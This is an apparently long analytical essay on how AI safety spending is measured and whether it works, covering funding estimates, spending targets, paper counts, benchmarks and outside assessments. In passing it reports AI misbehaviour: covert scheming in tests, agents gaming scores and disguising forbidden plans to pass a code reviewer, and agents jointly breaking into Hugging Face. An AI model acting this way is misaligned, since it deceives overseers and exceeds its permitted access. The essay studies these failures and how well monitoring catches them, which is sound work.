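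A reader's table in the comments on *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* put total funding for the field at $189 million, including $30 million for AI companies. The company figure is about the same as McAleese's old estimate, so someone quoting the total could wrongly assume it covers company work properly. The original sum was $20 million too low and was corrected after another reader noticed.

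Spending at universities is even harder to estimate. McAleese's model puts academic research at between $220,000 and $64 million a year, depending on whether it counts only academics close to the effective altruism movement or also those who work on related topics such as robustness. He settles on about $1 million a year plus the NSF programme.

The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* is more recent and regularly updated. It lists funders for people who want to apply for grants, donate or work in grantmaking, so it isn't about companies' internal research. It warns that many of its numbers are best guesses and that some money appears in more than one row, for example when one funder gives through another. Anyone calculating a total would have to remove the repeated sums first.

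None of these sources supports a current total for the field that includes company work. Adding up grants gives a usable minimum for research outside the companies. Company spending has to be taken from estimates like the one for Anthropic, in which the low and high cases differ almost eightfold for the same six months.

### One billion dollars against three denominators

The choice of denominator can matter as much as the amount of safety spending. Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic together spent $1 billion on safety in a year, an invented figure. People could compare it with any of these amounts.

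| Denominator | Amount | $1 billion as a share | Question it helps to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital expenditure planned by four large companies for 2026 | $725 billion | 0.14% | How large is safety work next to the build-out of AI infrastructure? |
| Operating expenses of OpenAI and Anthropic, 2025 | about $46.7 billion | 2.1% | How much of its resources does a developer give to safety? |
| Research budgets of the same two companies, assumed to be half of expenses | about $23.3 billion | 4.3% | How do developers divide research between safety and other aims? |

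The share is 31 times higher in the last row than in the first, although safety spending is the same in both. The research figure is an assumption because OpenAI's accounts, as reported, don't give a usable split. Epoch AI put research compute alone at 42% of Anthropic's expenses for 2025, so half is a reasonable guess once researchers' pay is included.

Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned to spend the $725 billion, Tom's Hardware reported after their first-quarter results. The total is a poor measure of any laboratory's priorities, even though it makes safety spending look tiny. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is among the four, and the money pays for data centres that will also run search engines, advertising and other companies' software. Some of it buys chips that safety researchers will use. If Amazon buys chips and Anthropic rents them for an alignment experiment, the purchase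 counts towards the $725 billion and the rent towards the $1 billion.

The 0.14% figure also compares one year of research with spending on chips and buildings that last several years. If they lasted five years on average, the $725 billion in capital expenditure would come to $145 billion for each year of use, and $1 billion would be 0.7% of that.

Operating expenses are a better denominator for comparing a developer's safety spending with everything else it pays for. But safety's share falls when the company spends more to serve new customers, even if its research doesn't change. Research budgets avoid that problem and are the right denominator for judging how a company's leaders divide its researchers and chips. They are less useful for judging safeguards, which are partly a cost of serving customers.

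### The call for one third

In *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to give at least a third of their AI research and development budgets to safety and ethical use. That share is a recommendation, whereas the ratios describe actual spending. The paper has 25 authors, including Russell and several other leading AI researchers, and *Science* published a version in May 2024.

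They argued that AI was progressing quickly, with investment in training the most advanced models tripling every year and companies holding enough cash to scale up much further. Training bigger models would not solve the main safety problems, in their view, so people had to work on those problems directly, and few had. They thought that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. They admitted that nobody knew whether technical work could solve the problems in time, but they thought more research might well make progress because so little had been done on many of them.

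Bengio and colleagues list nine areas of research that would count towards the one-third share. The right-hand column, which is not from their paper, sorts these areas by the three counts used in earlier sections.

| Area | Where it mostly belongs |
|---|---|
| Oversight and honesty, such as catching false but convincing answers | Narrow count |
| Robustness in new situations | Narrow count |
| Interpretability and transparency | Narrow count, if the purpose is safety |
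| Reducing bias and including the values of many populations | Partly narrow count |
| Emerging failures, such as a model taking control of its own reward | Narrow count |
| Testing whether a model would use dangerous abilities | Narrow count |
| Testing for dangerous capabilities | Middle count |
| Assessing risks in their social context | Middle count |
| Resilience against AI-enabled influence campaigns, cyberattacks and biological threats | Middle count, or outside all three |

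A company could therefore meet the target with only a modest amount of alignment research, for example by spending heavily on defences against cyberattacks. Protecting a model from theft isn't on the list, although the same paper recommends that governments require strong information security.

The paper doesn't derive the one-third figure from anything. It calls a third "comparable" to funding for capabilities, but if the rest of the budget goes to capabilities, they get twice as much as safety. Another witness at the 2023 Senate hearing asked for a larger share. Center for AI Policy's *Takeaways From July 25 Senate Judiciary Hearing* quotes a call for the world to invest at least as much in protection as in capabilities, which would mean at least half of the combined total.

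Both targets are far above current spending. A third is between five and six times Anthropic's estimate of 6% for July. A third of the $23.3 billion assumed for OpenAI and Anthropic together would be about $7.8 billion.

Judging by the NSF, public funders spend only a small share of their computer science money on AI safety. McAleese puts the NSF's yearly computer science budget at about $1 billion, so the agency's AI safety programme was about 1% of that. Safety's share of the NSF's AI research would be higher, because AI is only part of computer science. Even if the NSF spent only $100 million a year on AI, though, the programme would be about a tenth of that.

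### Could companies spend a third well?

Finding people to do the work would be difficult. At $2.85 million each, $7.8 billion would pay for about 2,700 researchers, seven times as many as Glass.ai found at four companies. McAleese cites an argument by 80,000 Hours, a career advice organisation, that AI safety lacks talent more than money, because funders can raise money quickly but researchers take time to train. If companies had to reach a third within a year, many would probably fund weak projects.

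The shortage may partly result from low funding in the past, since training programmes also cost money. But a lack of experienced supervisors soon limits how many researchers extra money can train. SERI MATS, a programme that pairs new safety researchers with mentors, accepted only about 60 of its 460 applicants in the summer of 2023, although it cost less than $1 million. McAleese suspects that it could have found more good students but not enough good mentors. The companies employ many of the people who could mentor. They can also move experienced staff from capabilities work, as Anthropic did in 2026, and spend more on compute for the researchers they have. A target that rose over several years would give them time to make these changes.

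Public funders could also use prizes or advance market commitments, both of which Bengio and colleagues suggest. In an advance market commitment, a funder promises to buy a product that meets a set standard if somebody develops it. Neither approach requires the funder to pick the right researchers beforehand, but somebody still has to write a standard for something like honesty in a model, which may be the hardest part.

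A more serious weakness is that a company could meet the target by relabelling existing work as safety. By the wide count, which includes routine post-training, the invented company from earlier sections already uses a third of its training and research compute for safety. It could claim to have met the target without changing anything, while alignment research received 5%. By the middle count, it would have to more than double its safety compute to meet the target.

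The list of nine areas gives some protection, because routine post-training isn't an open research problem. But the paper also counts money that goes towards "ensuring AI safety and ethical use", which could cover almost anything. Barnes told the Future of Life Institute Podcast that "safety washing" was already happening in companies and governments, and that he saw no good remedy except to call it out and ask people what they mean by safety. A target could give somewhat better protection if companies also had to publish a list of their largest safety projects, as suggested in the section on company accounts.

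Even if a company really spent a third on safety, risk might not fall by much, because nobody has shown how risk changes with the share. Gan's theoretical model covers this relation, but it isn't evidence of how strong it is in practice. Suppose one company gives safety 10% of a $10 billion research budget, or $1 billion, and another gives it half of a $500 million budget, or $250 million. The second company's share is much larger, but the first may learn more, and everyone can use its results if it publishes them. A company could also raise its share by cutting capabilities research, which might reduce risk without adding to knowledge about alignment.

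Russell's 2024 talk suggests a deeper problem with measuring safety as a share of spending. He thinks it is a mistake to build powerful systems first and then try to make them safe, which he compares to having to make whatever is inside an alien spaceship harmless after it lands on Earth. He wants developers to build systems that are safe by construction, as engineers do with aircraft and nuclear power plants. If he is right, a company that spends a third of its budget on correcting large language models may still be spending the other two thirds on the wrong technology. In the kind of AI he prefers, safety would be part of the design, so it would be hard to budget for separately.

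The best reply to these doubts is that a target doesn't need to be optimal to improve on current spending. A target could also ease competitive pressure. Bengio and colleagues warn that careful developers may fall behind those willing to take more risks, and Barnes compares the race to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does what is best for itself and both end up worse off. If only one company moved a third of its research to safety, it might lose its lead, but if governments required the same of all its competitors, much of that disadvantage would go away. This only works if they all use the same definition of safety research. Relabelling other work as safety would weaken the requirement as well as make the spending figures less accurate.

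Another way to estimate how much spending is enough is to put a value on the deaths it could prevent. Stanford GSB (2026) describes such a calculation by Charles Jones, an economist there. US agencies generally value preventing one death at about $10 million, so removing a 1% chance of death is worth about $100,000 per person, more than a year of US GDP per head (about $86,000). Spread over 20 years, that would be $5,000 a year, or roughly 6% of GDP.

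A forum post, *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs*, summarises Jones's results as 1 to 8% of GDP, or $290 billion to $1.5 trillion a year for the United States. The two ranges don't quite match, because if 1% of GDP is $290 billion, 8% is about $2.3 trillion. An OOM is an order of magnitude, or a factor of ten, so the title means that spending should be more than 1,000 times higher. For that to be true at the low end of the dollar range, current spending would have to be below $290 million. If current spending is already $1 billion, the dollar range is 290 to 1,500 times that amount.

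Jones's argument is a good reason to take even small risks seriously, but the $100,000 per person is the value of removing the whole 1% risk. The same reasoning would justify only $10,000 per person if all the extra research removed a tenth of that risk, and nothing if the money paid for product work relabelled as research.

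## Checking what the money produced

Even a complete record of alignment spending wouldn't show whether the research worked. Outsiders can count a company's papers, check its models' scores on safety tests, and try to judge whether the models have become less dangerous. Papers are easy to count but weak evidence about risk. Suppose the invented company from earlier sections publishes 40 alignment papers in a year, and its newest model fabricates records in 5% of tests, down from 10%. The risk could still have grown if the model has learned to recognise tests, or if customers now trust it with prescriptions instead of appointments.

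### Counting safety papers

In 2024 researchers at Georgetown University found that safety accounted for about 2% of AI research, Semafor reported. It accounted for 5% of the 172,621 AI papers that American authors published between 2017 and 2021, or roughly 8,600 papers, and 1% of China's. The researchers counted a paper if experts would consider it highly relevant to AI safety, and they included topics such as bias, so alignment's share would be smaller.

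These figures are out of date, since the American and Chinese ones end before ChatGPT came out. They also provide little information about the companies that matter most today. OpenAI did not appear as a major contributor, because a count of papers favours large organisations that publish a lot, such as Google and Microsoft.

Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, studied 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. The papers came from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from a language model, the researchers classified 1,178 of them as safety and reliability research, including 383 from the companies. That was about 15% of the companies' papers, compared with 11.5% of the universities'. (The companies' share would be 18% if the published total for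 all their papers already included the 383, but the sums suggest that it doesn't.)

The rise from 2% to 15% doesn't mean that safety's share grew sevenfold, because Strauss and colleagues looked only at generative AI and at leading institutions. Their definition of safety is also at least as broad as the middle count's, ranging from alignment to the reliability of systems already in use.

A breakdown by topic is more useful for someone interested in alignment. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, found 80 relevant papers by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI from January 2022 to July 2024. They included technical research on developing AI that is unlikely to cause large-scale harm through misuse or accidents. The largest topics were:

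- better use of human feedback in training, with 31 papers
- interpretability, with 19
- robustness to unusual inputs, with 10
- tests for dangerous capabilities, with 9

Delaney and colleagues found only one paper that deliberately built small examples of misaligned models to study, and none on controlling models that might be misaligned. The largest topic, human feedback, also has commercial uses. The researchers expected companies to have little incentive to work on some of the neglected topics, which is a reason for outside funders to consider them. They did not count the companies' other papers, so their figures don't show what share of the companies' published research was about safety. They corrected an early version because faulty code had left out relevant papers.

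*How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* (2026), a post on the site fi-le.net, tracks how safety's share of each company's publications changed over time. Its author collected 59 posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, then used a language model to pick out the safety work by title. The share rose at OpenAI, rose slightly at Google DeepMind and fell at Anthropic. This is weak evidence, because the result depends on how the model applied the word "safety" to titles. The author also suggests that Anthropic's product teams may be posting more, which would lower safety's share even if the company did as much safety research as before.

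None of these counts includes unpublished work, so they can overstate or understate safety's share of a company's research. Suppose a company finishes 100 projects and 10 of them, or 10%, are on safety. If it publishes 8 of the safety projects but only 20 of the other 90, to keep its methods from competitors, safety makes up 29% of its papers. If it publishes 2 safety projects and 45 others, safety makes up 4%.

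Companies have reasons to hold back both kinds of research. Delaney and colleagues point out that published safety work can reveal defences to attackers, and that some of it helps competitors make their models more capable. Some researchers don't want to write a paper.

Dividing spending by the number of papers would therefore give a meaningless price per paper. If the invented company published 42 papers from its $210 million of alignment research, each would seem to cost $5 million. If it kept half of them secret, the apparent price would double, although the research was the same.

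### Safety tests that reward capability

Test results are closer to what the money is for, but a model's safety score can improve without any safety research. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, studied how often this might happen. Their title is a name for presenting progress in capabilities as progress in safety. They proceeded in three steps:

1. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 benchmarks (standard tests) of general capability, such as mathematics, medical questions and common-sense reasoning.
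2. They combined these into a single capability score for each model, using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted mix of benchmarks along which the models differ most, and here it captured about 71% of the variation.
3. They compared the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark.

The comparison uses Spearman's rank correlation, which is 100% if the two rankings are identical, near zero if they are unrelated and −100% if one is the reverse of the other. The formula is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of models and d is the difference between a model's two ranks. If five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on capability and 1, 3, 2, 4, 5 on safety, the squared differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 90%.

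Here are some of the results. A higher score on each test means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What earns a high score | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions | 33.2% |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts meant to defeat a model's safety training | −31.4% |
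| MACHIAVELLI, power score | Not seeking power in text-based games | −46.1% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. TruthfulQA was therefore at least as closely tied to general capability as a typical capability benchmark. A company that stopped all its alignment research and trained a larger model could probably still report a better TruthfulQA score. Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks had this problem.

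The negative correlations matter just as much for judging spending. More capable models tended to be more sycophantic, so if a company's models became more capable while its sycophancy score stayed level, the company may have done a lot of useful work.

A high correlation with general capability shows that capability gains could raise a benchmark's scores, but not that they caused a particular improvement. The property being measured can still matter, since a model that repeats fewer falsehoods is better whatever the cause. A benchmark with a low correlation isn't necessarily good, because random scores would also have a correlation near zero. The results come from models available by mid-2024, and Ren and colleagues left out areas without established benchmarks, such as transparency.

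Comparing the same model before and after a change in its training avoids much of the problem. Ren and colleagues accept this in principle but think that researchers tend to stop making such comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular. They prefer benchmarks that separate safety from capability by design, and want anyone who publishes a new one to report its correlation with capability.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026) finds that in tests of AI agents, the correlation between capability and safety averaged close to zero among models from the same organisation. Models with similar capability scores also differed in safety depending on who made them. This is encouraging because it suggests that developers' choices affect safety, though those choices could concern priorities or methods as much as budgets. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a review of research on agents, describes safety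 and capability gains as only partly correlated. It reports that safety training made agents less vulnerable than greater capability alone would predict.

*What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) covers 56 benchmarks and finds that those for the same capability usually rank models similarly, while those for the same aspect of safety often don't. For refusal and bias, the correlations between benchmarks were often near zero or negative. The researchers don't take this as proof that the tests are bad, since refusal may consist of several different skills. But a company can choose which of several accurate results to publish, and a reader who sees only one can't tell how the model did on the others.

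### Reading a company's own results

OpenAI reported that misaligned outcomes in one of its internal tests fell from 18.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 3.4% for GPT-6 Astra. The fall may well reflect good alignment research, but Astra is also the more capable model, and the two percentages can't separate the effect of the research from the effect of greater capability. Calculating a correlation wouldn't help, because with only two models it is always 100% or −100%.

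Suppose OpenAI had run the same test on 20 models and found that a model as capable as Astra would normally fail 10% of the time. Greater capability would then explain 8.8 points of the fall, and the other 6.6 points would be a better estimate of what alignment work added. If more capable models normally did worse on the test, alignment work would account for more than the whole fall.

An agent's results also depend on its "harness", the surrounding software that gives it tools and keeps track of its work, as OpenAI explains in a post on outside evaluations. OpenAI wants evaluators to report which claim a test was meant to check. The comparison between Sol and Astra is fair only if both used equivalent harnesses. A better score in one test doesn't guarantee that the next model will be safe to release, as OpenAI found when it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra.

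An earlier experiment had a better design because it compared versions of the same model, so greater general capability is unlikely to explain the results. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) describes how the company and Apollo Research measured how often models took covert actions, which means deliberately withholding or distorting information relevant to a task. They then trained versions of two models to read and reason about rules against scheming before acting. The rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4% for o3 and from 8.7% to 0.3% for o4-mini.

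OpenAI acknowledges that the models may have become better at noticing when they were being tested. If a model behaves well only when it suspects a test, the measured rate of bad behaviour falls while the behaviour customers see stays the same. Rare but serious failures also remained.

Having a competitor run the tests removes one source of bias. In August 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI published tests of each other's models, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each other's AI Models* describes. Anthropic judged o3 and o4-mini to be at least as well aligned as its own models, which is more credible than the same claim from OpenAI would have been. But both models took covert actions in the scheming tests published three weeks later, so a good result from one careful tester didn't rule out problems that another would find.

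### When research costs $4 an hour

In 2023 OpenAI's Superalignment team wanted to build an automated alignment researcher. An experiment at Anthropic later showed that a limited version is possible. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten known failures in small open models. The failures included deception, sycophancy, jailbreaks, power seeking and reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in how its work is scored.

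For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read earlier research, proposed a training method, trained the model for about 30 minutes on one chip and submitted it for scoring. The agents could read one another's results but never saw the test questions. A monitor checked their code for forbidden shortcuts, such as copying the behaviour of a stronger model.

Chen and colleagues designed the scoring to discourage narrow fixes. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and a method's score on each was the share of the gap to a perfect result that it closed. They combined these shares with a geometric mean, which is zero if any share is zero. With two benchmarks, a method that closed 90% of one gap and none of the other would score 0, while one that closed 40% of each would score 40%. They also rejected methods that clearly harmed the model's general abilities.

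On all ten failures, the leading method beat the untrained model on an extra benchmark the agents had not worked on. The methods also helped models up to 4.7 times larger. This is better evidence than a rise in the original scores because it shows the agents had not just trained the models for particular tests.

Chen and colleagues also asked 28 human researchers, with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety, to spend up to eight hours each developing an idea. They received 30 ideas, covering seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Giving the agents a human idea to start from didn't improve their results.

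Chen and colleagues say the comparison between humans and agents was unequal. The humans couldn't test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of about 150 attempts. Picking the highest of 150 noisy scores also favours lucky ones. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both scored above zero and left the model's general abilities intact, so the agents had little to beat. Human researchers given a week, a chip and about 150 attempts might have done much better.

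Each agent cost about $4 an hour to run, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. Five agents working for the full 48 hours would cost $960, less than the $1,200 for one person's eight hours. The $4 excludes the chips used for training. If those added another $4 an hour per agent, the total would be about $1,900, which is still very cheap for a method that reduces a known failure.

These prices make spending a worse measure of effort. A company that replaced 1,000 hours of human work with the same number of agent hours would cut its alignment spending on that work from $150,000 to $4,000, though it might be getting more useful methods than before. If it kept spending $150,000, it would get 37,500 agent hours, but its budget wouldn't change. An hour of an agent's work isn't equivalent to an hour of a person's, so neither the budget nor the number of hours measures progress. A company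 would do better to report its human hours, agent hours and compute separately, along with how many of the results people had checked.

Cheap research also makes scores on public benchmarks less impressive. A low rate of sycophancy used to suggest months of work, but agents may now achieve it in two days. If a company lets agents work on the benchmarks it publishes, results on tests the agents could not optimise for are more informative.

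In a separate trial, an agent based on Claude Sonnet 5 worked for about 60 hours on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% in an automated audit of the ten failures, while the released model, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72%. The early version had already received some alignment training, the audit didn't measure every failure that the full training was meant to prevent, and the last seven points may be the hardest to gain. The gap therefore doesn't show that Anthropic wasted most of what it spent on the full training.

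The bigger limitation is that these failures already had good tests. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) argues that much alignment research consists of vague tasks whose results are hard for people to check. Automated researchers could then produce a convincing case that a model is safe, with mistakes that neither people nor other agents notice, and the company would release the model with false confidence. This could happen even if no agent was trying to deceive anyone.

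Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%, by the agents in Anthropic's experiment. Mostly an agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance, but some disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from these attempts. Cheating would be harder to catch on a task without clear benchmarks, and paying people to check the work could cost far more than the $4 an hour for producing it. A budget that counts only the cost of running agents would leave out the cost of this checking.

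### What outside assessors can check

Published tests leave a reader dependent on what the company chooses to run and report. OpenAI's agreements of November 2026 with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire are meant to reduce this dependence. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months, thezvi reports. It will look for evidence on four claims:

- OpenAI's training did not reward models for subverting its controls.
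- Strong tests do not get the models to try.
- The models have not tried during internal use.
- The models' reasoning would reveal an attempt.

Apollo could find clear evidence against any of these claims, but proving them would be much harder. If assessors run 3,000 independent tests and see no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 0.1% (at 95% confidence, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of tests). At that rate, a company that runs a million similar tasks a day would have about 1,000 failures a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use and that the model doesn't recognise them as tests.

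Transluce comes closest to checking what OpenAI's alignment money has produced, because it will examine the quality and coverage of the company's own alignment tests. It has six weeks and can't publish results about unreleased models. A second assessment of about eight weeks may follow in early 2027. METR had proposed a broad survey, but it will study misaligned behaviour in one large training run.

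The arrangement falls short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman promised in September. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that OpenAI can withhold information for security or commercial reasons and will choose which employees Apollo can talk to. Mother Jones' parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but thezvi, who welcomes the assessments, also concludes that they don't fulfil the promise. None of the assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired argue that the arrangement makes it easy for the company to hide problems.

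These investigations are still much longer than the one after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, for which three outside researchers had six days on site, according to Mother Jones. The researchers had so much material to read that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. More time should let assessors read more of the evidence themselves.

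A broader outside check is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine companies on 37 indicators. For the July edition, seven experts, including Stuart Russell, reviewed public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Four companies did not answer it, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*. These are the grades for the three highest-ranked companies:

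| Company | Overall | Information sharing | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | B- | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | B- | D |

All six other companies received an F for existential safety, which covers whether a company is prepared for AI that could threaten humanity. An overall grade can hide this weakness because a company can partly make up for it by publishing more, since ten of the 37 indicators concern information sharing and only four concern existential safety. The separate grades are therefore more useful than the overall grade for judging whether alignment research is working.

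The index's grades mostly reflect what companies do and disclose, not how often their models cause harm. Its evidence ends on 3 June 2026, before the attack on Hugging Face. The index is a useful guide to which companies take precautions, but Anthropic's C+ and OpenAI's C don't show that Anthropic got more safety for its money.

### Is alignment keeping up?

In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (Windows on Theory, 2026), Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, says he thinks models are becoming better aligned as they become more capable, but not fast enough for the higher stakes. They still behave dishonestly at times, exploit flaws in how they are scored, and are vulnerable to determined attackers. He calls the graphs fake because they illustrate his intuitions rather than plot data.

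His argument is easier to test if we break expected harm into three parts:

> expected harm = number of tasks × failure rate × average harm per failure

In OpenAI's internal test, the failure rate fell by a factor of about 5.5 between Sol and Astra. If the rate in real use fell by the same factor and customers gave Astra ten times as many tasks, there would be about 1.8 times as many failures as before. If each failure also did twice as much damage, because the model had access to more important systems, expected harm would be about 3.6 times as high. The alignment research would still have been worth doing, since without it the harm would have been 20 times as high.

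*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) argues that GPT-5 may count as less safe than GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019, because GPT-2 could not have helped anyone design a weapon. A more capable model can therefore be more dangerous than its predecessor even if it follows instructions better.

Barak's optimism about the trend deserves some caution. If alignment scores rise along with capability, some of the improvement may come from capability itself, as Ren and colleagues warn. That part would benefit users but wouldn't be evidence that alignment spending had worked. In his March post, Barak was also encouraged by seeing little significant scheming or collusion among models, since this lets companies use some models to monitor others. Four months later, OpenAI's agents worked together to break into Hugging Face. This weakens his most hopeful point, though it doesn't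 prove that models would cover for one another when acting as monitors. It also supports his warning that companies need to align large groups of agents as well as single models.

He also rejects the idea that today's models are aligned well enough to take over alignment research. He expects progress to need many rounds of experiments, and thinks AI can help with them but won't be a "magic bullet". Anthropic's experiment fits this view fairly well. The agents were good at reducing failures, but people first had to choose and define those failures and build tests to measure them.

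The best evidence on whether alignment is keeping up would be a record of serious incidents in real use, relative to how much work the models do. No company publishes one in a form that allows comparisons. According to ITPro, California's attorney general, who is suing OpenAI, alleges that the attack on Hugging Face was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". It is hard to say whether 80 is a lot without knowing how many tasks the agents carried out.

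Better monitoring would also distort such a record at first. If a company has 100 incidents a year and detects 20 of them, it reports 20. If alignment research then halves the number of incidents while new monitors raise the detection rate to 80%, it reports 40, twice as many as before. To correct for this, the company would need to test its monitors with staged incidents and publish the share they catch.
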